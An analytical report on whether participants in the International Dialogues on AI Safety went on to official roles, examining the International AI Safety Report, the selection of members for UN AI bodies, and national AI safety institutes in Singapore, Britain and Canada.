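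The report also has smaller links to IDAIS through its reviewers. Four other IDAIS signatories, Tino Cuéllar, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, commented informally on the 2026 edition. They were among dozens of informal reviewers, so their involvement is better evidence that the signatories are well connected than that they are influential. Zhipu AI, two of whose people have signed IDAIS statements, was an industry reviewer in January 2025, but no Chinese company is on the equivalent list for 2026.

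### What the panel can do

Donelan and Bengio presented the panel together in February 2024. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced 32 members and said the guiding principles drew on bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for governments. Clifford had made the same comparison to MPs but cautioned that it was not exact.

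The panel advises the chair and must meet at least twice during the preparation of each report. In the interim report, Bengio thanked its members for early comments that shaped the scope and for later feedback on the full draft. The 2026 edition describes the panel as giving only technical feedback. Members are also to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the list that the UK government updated in July 2025.

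That last duty gives Zeng a formal reason to bring an international assessment of AI risk to Chinese officials. Anyone China nominated would have had the same duty, whether or not they had ever attended a dialogue. China has kept Zeng on the panel, and Japan, Germany and India have also kept their original members, while Britain replaced Angela McLean, its chief scientific adviser, with an adviser from the technology department.

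The United States did not keep a nominee on the panel. It still had one on the July 2025 list, but Bengio and colleagues do not include it among the countries and organisations they name in the 2026 edition. Each government decides whether to keep filling its seat. Bengio can choose his own advisers, but neither he nor the secretariat can make the United States nominate someone to the panel.

### Can a campaigner run a neutral assessment?

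Bengio wants governments to do more about AI, which makes him an awkward choice to chair a report that is not supposed to recommend policy. Such a report is useful only if governments that disagree about regulation can all trust it. An official who doubts the more alarming forecasts could reasonably wonder whether Bengio, who had called for a pause in AI development, would weigh the evidence on both sides evenly.

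Bengio has remained outspoken since taking the job. While chairing the report, he signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, all of which urge action on severe risks. He is also scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer forms of AI, so he has an institutional as well as an intellectual interest in how seriously people take AI risks.

The November 2023 commission tried to deal with this by barring policy recommendations. The 2024 rules went further by requiring contributors to be open about their interests, state where experts agree and present disagreements objectively. Panel members could also see a near-final draft and have any remaining objections noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report ends with a page headed "Differing views". The tables of contents of the full 2025 and 2026 reports have no such heading, either because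 panel members were satisfied or because their objections went into footnotes.

Each edition also has a disclaimer about the chair's own views. The 2024 and 2025 disclaimers state that the report does not represent them. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent", which is closer to how readers will see the report.

Bengio tries to keep his roles as AI researcher and chair separate. In *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026), an interview in Transformer, he argued that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest, and compared it to the way they manage nuclear risks. The interviewer noted that he was speaking as an AI researcher and not as chair. The distinction is sensible, but most people who read both the interview and the report will remember that they come from the same person. AAP's press release for the 2026 edition, *2026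 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, blurs the distinction further, because in it Bengio, speaking as chair, called the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards a critical challenge.

There are decent replies to the objection. Most researchers who know enough to chair such a report have already taken a public position on AI risk, and a chair who had said nothing in public by late 2023 would probably have been less informed or less well known. Governments also knew his views, since his warnings were famous by the time of the summit. And he works with people who disagree with him. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton has been a senior adviser on every edition, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group in January 2025. Both are well known for their scepticism about claims of imminent catastrophe.

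The safeguards are weaker on emphasis. A report can make no recommendations and still affect how alarmed readers are, through the risks it covers and the space it gives each one. The chair makes these choices. He also decides how to treat differing views when the panel cannot reach consensus, and fewer people will read a dissenting footnote than the executive summary.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered. Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation and was meant to avoid duplicating the UN Scientific Panel. It also brought the report closer to its original commission, since the governments at Bletchley had asked for a narrow report on frontier AI. People who care most about the dropped subjects could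 still see the change as reflecting Bengio's priorities as a campaigner. Because his preferences matched those of the governments that commissioned the report, it is very hard to tell how much his own views mattered.

A second chair with different instincts would be a stronger check than any existing rule. The UN Scientific Panel already has co-chairs, one of whom is Bengio.

Governments and companies could advise the report's writers but not overrule them. The writers had full discretion over the text, but government nominees helped to shape the scope and commented on drafts, companies also reviewed drafts, and British civil servants ran much of the process. The secretariat for the 2026 edition consisted of nine people from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and five from Mila. Officials therefore overstated the report's independence when they wrote, in the UK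 government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that there was no industry or government influence over the content.

### The next edition

The last published arrangements do not specify who will lead a third report. The UK government agreed with the participating countries that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025, and he chaired the edition published in February 2026. The UK also agreed to provide the secretariat until the countries agree on a suitable long-term home, so it remains the host by default, but there is no equivalent rule for the chair.

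The summits that gave the report its audience are in a similar position. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* reports that hosts have been announced through 2028, but that the series has informal governance and an ad hoc secretariat. Future summits will therefore offer occasions to present a new edition, but there is no permanent organisation to produce one.

Robert Trager, who signed three IDAIS statements, has worked on this problem without holding a post on the report. He helped to convene a workshop in July 2024 and was a core contributor to the resulting paper on international scientific assessments, which the Carnegie Endowment published that August. The paper credited the British-led report with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, and treated a shared scientific understanding as an early step towards collective action.

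The choice of the next chair will also matter for the dialogues, because under the current selection rules a new chair could replace every senior adviser, including Yao, Russell, Zhang and Hinton. Zeng would keep his seat as long as China wanted him there.

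## How were the members of the UN's AI bodies chosen?

The UN began selection for both of its AI bodies with an open call, and each time UN officials cut thousands of candidates down to about forty. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on his own authority in 2023, while the General Assembly voted on the members of the Scientific Panel in 2026. Neither body's published criteria mention unofficial dialogues. Zeng Yi, the only IDAIS signatory on the first body, had worked for UN agencies for more than three years before IDAIS existed.

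### Filling the High-Level Advisory Body

Guterres first proposed an AI advisory body in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. On 18 July 2023 he told the Security Council that he was convening one, and that it would report by the end of the year on options for governing AI (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023).

That deadline left little time for recruitment. The UN opened its call for nominations by email on 9 August, according to a mailing list post the next day (Moreira, 2023, *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*). Nominations closed on 31 August, just over three weeks later.

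The call was for people with leading expertise in AI governance or in a field that uses AI. They could come from government, industry, civil society or universities, and could nominate themselves. According to the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, officials would judge nominees on suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute, and would contact those under consideration directly. The UN also wanted a balance of regions, genders, ages and disciplines. These criteria are so loose that officials could use them to justify almost any choice among well-qualified people.

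The UN received more than 2,000 nominations and chose 39 members from 33 countries to serve for a year. An earlier plan, in the UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, had allowed for up to 32 experts, so officials evidently had some freedom to add people.

All 39 members served in a personal capacity and did not formally speak for a government or an employer, but many had close ties to government. The United Nations list of October 2023 includes the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Spain's secretary of state for AI and the Singapore government's chief AI officer. The nationalities on the list are only a rough guide to where members worked. James Manyika of Google appears under Zimbabwe, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, under Albania. Three more members are listed under the United States, so the body had more ties to American institutions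 than a count of nationalities suggests.

### The timetable and the first dialogue

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Guterres tells the Security Council that he is convening the body; Zeng briefs the same meeting |
| 9 August | The UN opens the call for nominations |
| 31 August | Nominations close |
| October, day uncertain | Scientists hold the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park |
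| 26 October | Guterres announces the members |
| 31 October | The Center for Human-Compatible AI publishes the IDAIS statement |

The 31 October date on the organisers' event page is probably the date of the announcement, because CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, said in a press release on the same day that the meeting took place "earlier this month".

This also matters for Bengio, because the British announcement of 2 November may have come several weeks after the dialogue rather than the two or three days implied by the event page. That would have given the meeting more time to influence the British choice, although Bengio was already advising the UK taskforce by then.

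The exact date makes little difference in Zeng's case. If the UN chose all its members from the nominations, as it says, someone had put his name forward by 31 August, at least a month before the meeting. The dialogue could then have helped him only in the final stage, and only if UN officials knew about a meeting that its organisers had not yet announced. The IDAIS organisers may also have invited Zeng partly because he had just briefed the Security Council.

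### Zeng Yi's earlier work for the UN

Zeng's UN work began with health and ethics. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health in September 2019, according to WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*. Zeng's official UN biography lists him as one of the group's experts. He contributed to the guidance that WHO published in June 2021 after two years of consultations, according to *WHO Guidance on Ethics and Governance of AI for Health* (2022) from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs.

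UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gave Zeng a larger role. In March 2020 it appointed 24 independent experts to draft a global recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) says the agency drew them from all its regions for geographical balance. Zeng coordinated one of the experts' six working groups that spring, according to a copy of UNESCO's page in IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*.

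He later joined the consultations between governments as a representative of China, according to his centre's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022). He had worked on the Recommendation first as an independent expert and then for his government before all 193 member states agreed to it in late 2021. Governments and UN officials had plenty of opportunity to see how he worked.

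Several of his UNESCO colleagues joined the Advisory Body with him. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, had chaired the UNESCO group, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist, had been a member. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, had also been a member, as India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* reported. At least four of the Advisory Body's 39 members had served on the 24-member UNESCO group.

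Gill is the most important of these connections. By 2023 he was the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and his office housed the Advisory Body's secretariat. He did not need IDAIS to know who Zeng was, though this does not prove that he picked Zeng.

Guterres also had a chance to hear Zeng speak at the Security Council meeting in July 2023. It was the Council's first formal meeting on AI and a signature event of Britain's month as its president, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Besides Guterres, the only briefers were Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Zeng also had a British connection as co-director of a China-UK research centre for AI ethics and governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become runaway horse*.

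According to the UN Security Council record of his speech, he argued that existing AI systems have no real understanding and should never replace human decisions, especially about nuclear weapons. He also said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, and that finding a solution might take decades. He suggested that the Council consider setting up an expert working group on AI for peace and security.

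About three months later, Zeng signed the Oxford statement, which said AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. He evidently held that view before the dialogue, and the UN knew his views when it appointed him. This is good evidence for the prior-standing explanation, at least in Zeng's case.

### Jaan Tallinn and Zhang Linghan

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer who helped found Skype, also sat on the Advisory Body. He is not among the signatories on FAR.AI's page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, or on the fuller list for Shanghai, though he co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so might have been expected at the dialogues.

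Tallinn had no known part in IDAIS. His documented link to it is indirect, as he co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark, who signed the IDAIS statement in Oxford. Tallinn was known for worrying about existential risk. According to his United Nations biography, he gives money to organisations that work on catastrophic risks and used to sit on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

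Zhang Linghan, the other Chinese member, has no documented link to the dialogues. She studies cyberspace law and the regulation of algorithms, and has been a visiting scholar at Cornell. Both she and Tallinn could have attended a meeting without signing its statement, but there is no evidence that either did. Her appointment alongside Zeng shows that the dialogues were not the only way for a Chinese expert to join the Advisory Body.

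Looser connections prove very little, because anyone who searched the careers of 39 prominent people would find a few by coincidence. For example, Vilas Dhar, an American member, had once been a senior fellow at the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue almost a year after his appointment.

### The rules for the Scientific Panel

In September 2024, governments agreed to create the scientific panel that the Advisory Body had recommended in its final report, but they still had to settle who could sit on it. A UN (2025) draft from June would have allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to governments' nominations. The UN (2025) draft of 17 July dropped both provisions and limited only the number of members from the same institution.

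Governments restored both provisions in the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted on 26 August. Evidently some of them cared a good deal about national balance and about having a say in the list. The resulting procedure had six steps:

1. The Secretary-General published criteria and opened a call for candidates, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025.
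2. Candidates disclosed any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest and committed to taking part in the panel's meetings, drafting and reviewing.
3. Three UN organisations reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO.
4. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people for their expertise, with attention to disciplines, gender, geography and countries' levels of technological development. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN.
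5. The General Assembly appointed them for three years, in a personal capacity.
6. The members elected two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The nationality limit meant that Chinese dialogue participants had to compete with every other Chinese candidate for two seats. On the Advisory Body, the same limit would have excluded one of the three Americans, and the ban on UN employees would have excluded Gill.

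More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and about 1.5 per cent were selected. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel* describes a call covering fields from software engineering and online harms to international law. The panel assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Knowledge of extreme risks, the main subject of IDAIS, was therefore only one of many possible qualifications.

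The final list had 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called the review of candidates independent. He presumably meant independent of governments, since three UN organisations carried it out. One of them, the technology office, is led by Gill and also helps coordinate the panel's secretariat.

Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments then had eight days before the Assembly met.

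### Why the United States voted against the panel

On 12 February the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not take part. The United States had asked for the recorded vote. The Assembly can make appointments without a vote, and it filled two seats on another UN body that way the same afternoon.

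The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the news agency AP (2026), she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

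She objected more to the institution than to its members. Two Americans were on the list, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but by late September it opposed all multilateral efforts to govern AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

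A fairly good answer to the charge of overreach is that the panel can assess evidence and publish reports but cannot make rules. The resolution also requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive". Spain's representative argued that AI requires governance that no state can build alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said that developing countries needed to be fairly included in shaping AI governance. An American official could reply that the panel's findings may encourage regulation even if the panel cannot regulate.

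The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to dismiss. Speaking for the European Union, Cyprus stressed that members serve in a personal capacity and called on them to protect the panel's independence. But Ukraine abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, Russia's nominee. According to the UN, Ukraine said he had close links to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Since the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him alone. Still, he is one of 40 members, and Ukraine supported the panel's creation.

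The United States had a point about transparency. The UN published the criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the organisations that reviewed them, but its FAQ does not give a shortlist, any scores or the names of those who nominated the successful candidates. Mexico's representative praised the diligence of the selection and Uruguay's regretted the vote, but neither explained how officials narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40. Britain urged the members to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Publishing these would make the panel's work more open, but would not explain how the UN chose its members.

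The public record would not show whether a nomination mentioned IDAIS or whether a reviewer knew someone from one of the meetings, which makes it harder to judge the dialogues' influence on who was chosen.

### The election of Bengio and Ressa

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and co-founded the news site Rappler. The rules reserved one post for a developed country and the other for a developing one, so she and Bengio did not compete for the same post.

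Bengio was the panel's only signatory from the first four dialogues, so his election cannot have depended on votes from others who signed at those meetings. Most of his fellow panel members would have known him for his Turing Award and for the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition had appeared the month before.

Electing two famous prize-winners fits the borrowed-authority explanation, although the panel's members chose them, not governments. The panel was new and the United States had just voted against it, so its members had good reason to want well-known leaders.

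Bengio joined the panel after signing four IDAIS statements, as the transmission explanation predicts. But he had been on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board since before the first dialogue, and he had spent more than two years leading an assessment with a purpose very similar to the panel's. His selection is unsurprising given that experience.

The co-chairs speak for the panel before the General Assembly, which they briefed on 19 June 2026, as EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) records. Bengio has less control over who his colleagues are on the panel than at the International AI Safety Report, because Guterres and the Assembly had settled the panel's membership before the co-chairs took office.

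### Why are the two Chinese members not IDAIS signatories?

At least 20 people from China signed an IDAIS statement between 2023 and 2025, so the panel's two Chinese seats could have gone to signatories. They went to Song Haitao and Wang Jian, who had signed none.

Their careers may partly explain why they were chosen. AP describes Song as dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that co-hosted the 2025 dialogue. His UN biography emphasizes his work connecting technical innovation with policymaking and industry. Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, has directed Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. Neither man's UN biography mentions research on AI safety, while IDAIS mainly sought out people concerned with extreme risks.

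The simplest explanation is that the UN and the organisers of IDAIS were looking for different kinds of expertise. It is still conjecture, because neither has explained these particular choices. Several others are possible:

- China may have nominated Song and Wang. The rules gave weight to governments' nominations, and Russia had nominated Neznamov, but there is no public evidence that China did the same.
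- China may have preferred people who build and apply AI. After the vote its representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries to develop their own AI skills and resources, as a core issue. Song and Wang suit that priority, although the statement does not mention them.
- The best-known Chinese signatories may not have applied. Zeng, for one, already had a seat on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio held posts on both projects, however, so the two were not incompatible.
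- Song or Wang may have attended a dialogue without signing, as Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory seems to have done.

The list of Chinese applicants would help most in choosing between these explanations. If several signatories applied and the UN chose none of them, taking part in the dialogues gave little advantage to a Chinese candidate. If no signatories applied, the choice of Song and Wang is almost no evidence of how the UN regarded the dialogues.

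## Which participants serve in AI safety institutes outside China?

Kwok-Yan Lam of Singapore is the only signatory of the first four IDAIS statements known to have run an AI safety institute outside China. Yoshua Bengio advises the British institute and chairs a group that advises the Canadian one. None of the other 56 signatories is listed with a post at the British, Canadian, American, Japanese or Korean institute, or at the European Union's AI Office.

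### Singapore

On 22 May 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for information and media, designated an existing research centre as the country's AI safety institute, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Lam had signed his first IDAIS statement in Beijing about ten weeks earlier, in March. On dates alone, this is one of the better cases for the view that dialogues lead to official posts.

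The centre's history makes this a much weaker example. In June 2022 Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced that IMDA had appointed the university to set up a national Digital Trust Centre, according to AppliedHE's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. Biometric Update's *Singapore to foster digital identity trust with new research center* named Lam as the expected first executive director. So he had very probably been running the centre for more than a year when he went to Beijing, and the new title came with the job he already had.

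IMDA chose the university, funded the centre jointly with the National Research Foundation (S$50 million in all, starting in October 2022), and later designated the centre as the institute. The centre works on "trust technologies". IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* gives as examples tools that keep data private during analysis and tools that check whether an AI system performs as expected. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the centre's objectives match those of the institute. The centre also already had funding and a host, so IMDA could presumably have an institute running sooner than by starting from nothing.

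Speed may have mattered, because other countries were setting up institutes and Singapore wanted to work with them. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes talks with the American and British institutes about joint research, shared methods and training. None of these reasons depends on Lam having attended a dialogue. IMDA may have valued a director who could talk to Chinese scientists as well as Western ones, but Lam could do that long before IDAIS. He was a professor at Tsinghua University from 2002 to 2010, according to SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), a biography from a Singaporean government conference on AI. Two of the four IDAIS conveners now work at Tsinghua, so he may have been invited through that connection.

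For the rest of his career, he has been a security engineer whom governments trust. He took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1990, works on cryptography and distributed systems, and founded or co-founded three companies. In 2020 he became a part-time consultant to INTERPOL and wrote a report for a Singapore ministry on quantum computers in law enforcement. He joined Singapore's Cybersecurity Hall of Fame in 2022. Little of this background concerns catastrophic risk from AI, but it shows that he already had a great deal of standing.

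His post is also less powerful than the title suggests. IMDA sets the institute's policy and represents it abroad, while Lam's centre does the technical work with IMDA as a partner. Much of that work is not directly about the extreme risks in the dialogue statements. The institute tests whether AI systems are safe in languages other than English and studies whether people become emotionally dependent on them. It has also worked with Korea's institute to study whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, leak data during routine jobs.

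Ong Chen Hui of IMDA signed in Venice four months after the designation, so her attendance cannot have contributed to it. AI safety institutes were on the agenda there, which gave the organisers an obvious reason to invite both her and Lam.

SCAI listed Lam as executive director of both the centre and the institute in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the research agenda that came out of Singapore's scientific exchange in 2026, does not list him as a contributor, though it lists ten people from IMDA, including Ong. IMDA handles the international work, so Lam's absence is not good evidence that he has left.

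### The United Kingdom

At the Bletchley summit the government presented the British institute as an evolution of the Frontier AI Taskforce and kept Ian Hogarth as chair, according to a report by the IET, a British engineering society. Bengio moved from the Taskforce's advisory board to the institute's, and UK AISI's *About* still listed him there in June 2026.

He is an adviser there and has no executive post. None of the nine people who have held the institute's most senior known jobs signed an IDAIS statement.

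| Name | Post at the institute | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, as he was at the Taskforce | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, until 2025 | Civil servant, including in the prime minister's private office |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, 2025–2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Government adviser and start-up founder |
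| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Civil servant, then head of safety at the Taskforce |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | Led the governance team at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist | Led teams at AI laboratories |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Led teams in research, including at Oxford |
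| Yarin Gal | Research director in March 2025 | University professor |

Ilott, the founding director, took the ordinary civil service route to the institute. He worked on Brexit, led the strategy team of the government's COVID taskforce and ran the domestic affairs team at Downing Street, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 he was promoted from running the institute to overseeing AI policy for the whole department. Burnikell had a similar start, working on COVID, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. He moved from the Taskforce to several posts at the institute, according to *Nate Burnikell*, his biography on the same government website.

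Beaumont's appointment was part of a change in the institute's mandate. In early 2025 the government had renamed it the AI Security Institute. SecurityInformed, a trade publication, described a new focus on cyberattacks, fraud and weapons, with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a partner. That autumn Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported Beaumont's appointment and said it appeared to cement the focus on national security. Hersey's (2025) *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called the appointment a step away from safety.

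That seems too strong. The institute still studies alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and whether people can keep control of systems that don't. It has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams for alignment work, according to Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026. Loss of control is also a central concern of the IDAIS statements. So the British government took up one of the dialogues' main subjects, and kept funding it after the institute changed its name, even though none of the institute's leaders had signed the statements.

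The same advertisement helps to explain why signatories do not get these jobs. The director would be chosen on merit in an open competition, and would lead about 200 staff as an equal partner of the chief research officer. Applicants needed a record of running complex organisations and advising ministers, but did not have to be AI experts if they could learn quickly. The post was open mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to Europeans with settled status. This would have excluded most Chinese and American citizens, and therefore many of the people who go to IDAIS.

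In August 2026 the institute named de Zoete as director, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete had already played a key role in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By the end of November he shared the title of director with Burnikell, according to the heading of their open letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

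The technical leadership changed too. In August 2025, Leung succeeded Matt Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser and began dividing her time between the institute and Downing Street (Markson (2025), *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On its recruitment page, UK AISI calls Irving its former chief scientist and Gal a former research director.

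At least four of the six leaders listed on UK AISI's *AISI Team* page in March 2025 have therefore left the posts they held then. The government could have replaced each of them with someone from the dialogues, but there is no evidence that it did or that any signatory wanted one of the jobs.

### Canada

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both held Canadian government advisory posts four years before the first IDAIS dialogue. The Ottawa Business Journal's *MindBridge CEO Fathi, University of Ottawa profs join feds’ AI advisory council* reports that Ottawa created an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in 2019, with Bengio as chair and Hinton as a member.

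Bengio was co-chair of the council when he publicly supported a Canadian safety institute. On 3 November 2023, the day after Rishi Sunak announced that Bengio would lead the international report, he told a reporter, "I think we need that" (Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*). The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had said a day earlier that he was considering the idea, and Britain and the United States had just announced institutes of their own. Bengio was therefore publicly endorsing an idea the minister had already raised, though he had the access to press for it in private and may well have done so.

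In the same interview, Bengio also asked for a licensing system in which companies would have to show independent scientists that their AI was safe. Champagne did not rule this out but said he would watch whether Canada's allies adopted it. Canada launched its institute in November 2024. By March 2025 the government's main AI bill had died in Parliament, and it was still relying on a voluntary code of conduct. Canada had followed Bengio's advice where its allies were doing the same thing, so it is hard to credit him with the institute.

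Bengio has chaired Canada's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group since early 2025. *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), dates the group's launch to February, and the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) presented it in March with Bengio as chair. The group advises both the minister and the new institute, including on the institute's research priorities. Bengio had already chaired a working group on responsible and safe AI within the older council, according to ISED's *Member biographies*.

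The group meets every six to eight weeks, which gives it regular access, but it has little independence. The minister appoints its unpaid members and chooses the chair from among them. The ministry runs the secretariat, can direct the programme of work, and must approve any report before the group publishes it.

Bengio is the only one of the group's ten members who has signed an IDAIS statement. Seven of the ten are professors, and four have worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto spent a year and a half at Anthropic, where he led a team that tested the company's models. Roger Grosse, also a computer scientist at Toronto, signed the Oxford statement in 2023 but is not in the group. Comparing two colleagues is weak evidence, since Grosse may have declined or had no interest, but the minister evidently did not use the IDAIS list as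 a shortlist.

The split between the two advisory bodies shows that the government wanted research expertise from the safety group and a stronger business focus from the older council. *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that, when the government created the safety group, it added executives from companies such as the AI developer Cohere and the retailer Canadian Tire to the council. The researchers sit mainly on the safety group, though Bengio sits on both.

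On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a third advisory body, the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which covers safety as well as faster adoption, national champions and Canadian-controlled computing. ISED says the council will build on the existing groups, not replace them. Members of the safety group serve two-year terms that the minister can renew once, so the first appointments should come up for renewal in early 2027. Whether Bengio stays on will be a fair indication of how much the government still wants his advice.

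### The United States, Japan, Korea and the European Union

No IDAIS signatory is listed with a job at any of these four bodies. But the lists could miss someone who took a post after signing, had already left one, or attended without signing, so someone who has led one of these bodies may still have taken part in an unofficial dialogue.

Their staff do meet dialogue participants elsewhere. Kim Myuhng Joo and Shinyuk Kang of Korea's institute, Yuma Kurihara of Japan's and Lisa Soder of the EU's AI Office all contributed, alongside Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, to the 2026 Singapore research agenda that Casper and Mindermann led. None of the four officials has signed an IDAIS statement. These institutes' best documented contact with the dialogue network is a government-organised meeting, which the four officials attended when they already had official jobs.

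The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also small. It will receive about $10 million this year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. The British institute receives £66 million a year, roughly nine times as much at the exchange rate in that article. A body as small as the American center has few senior posts, so the absence of signatories from it would be unsurprising even if attending a dialogue greatly helped a candidate.

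Governments can also fill posts by exchanging staff, without relying on outside networks such as those formed at academic meetings. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to exchange staff between their institutes, Transformer reported.

### How large is the dialogue route?

Of the ten people who have held the senior posts in Singapore and Britain described above, only Lam had signed a statement. He was almost certainly already in charge of the centre that became the institute. None of the ten is a clear case of a government hiring someone from outside after a dialogue.

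Far more people join the institutes through the usual routes than through the dialogues. The British institute's employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and many are young. Xander Davies, who leads a team that tries to break the safeguards on AI models, is a 25-year-old American who went there after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco. IDAIS mostly invites established professors and heads of organisations, so it could not have supplied many people like him. Junior staff might still have met dialogue participants as students or colleagues, as the Taskforce's recruits from Russell's centre presumably had. Those links come from universities and research groups, and would exist without the dialogues.

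Job conditions probably matter as much as the contacts. Running the British institute is a full-time government post with a top salary of £162,500 and an expected stay of at least three years. A professor who took it would have to leave or at least neglect their laboratory, whereas serving on an advisory board takes a few hours every month or two. Bengio has taken advisory posts in Britain and Canada and remained a professor in Montreal. Lam could direct an institute without giving up his university career because Singapore put its institute inside his university.

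## What official roles do the Chinese participants hold?

Xue Lan has the most formal government post of the well-known Chinese participants. He chairs the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on governing AI, and that committee was making policy two years before IDAIS first met. Zeng Yi took a clearly new post, head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, after he began signing statements. Both men, along with Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, helped build CnAISDA, which represents China abroad but does not test AI models. None of the four is known to have joined the official US-China talks on AI that opened in September 2026.

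### Four careers

Chinese academics fill government advisory bodies, and officials consult them on new policy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) contrasts this with the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. A well-known Chinese professor can therefore influence policy without a government title.

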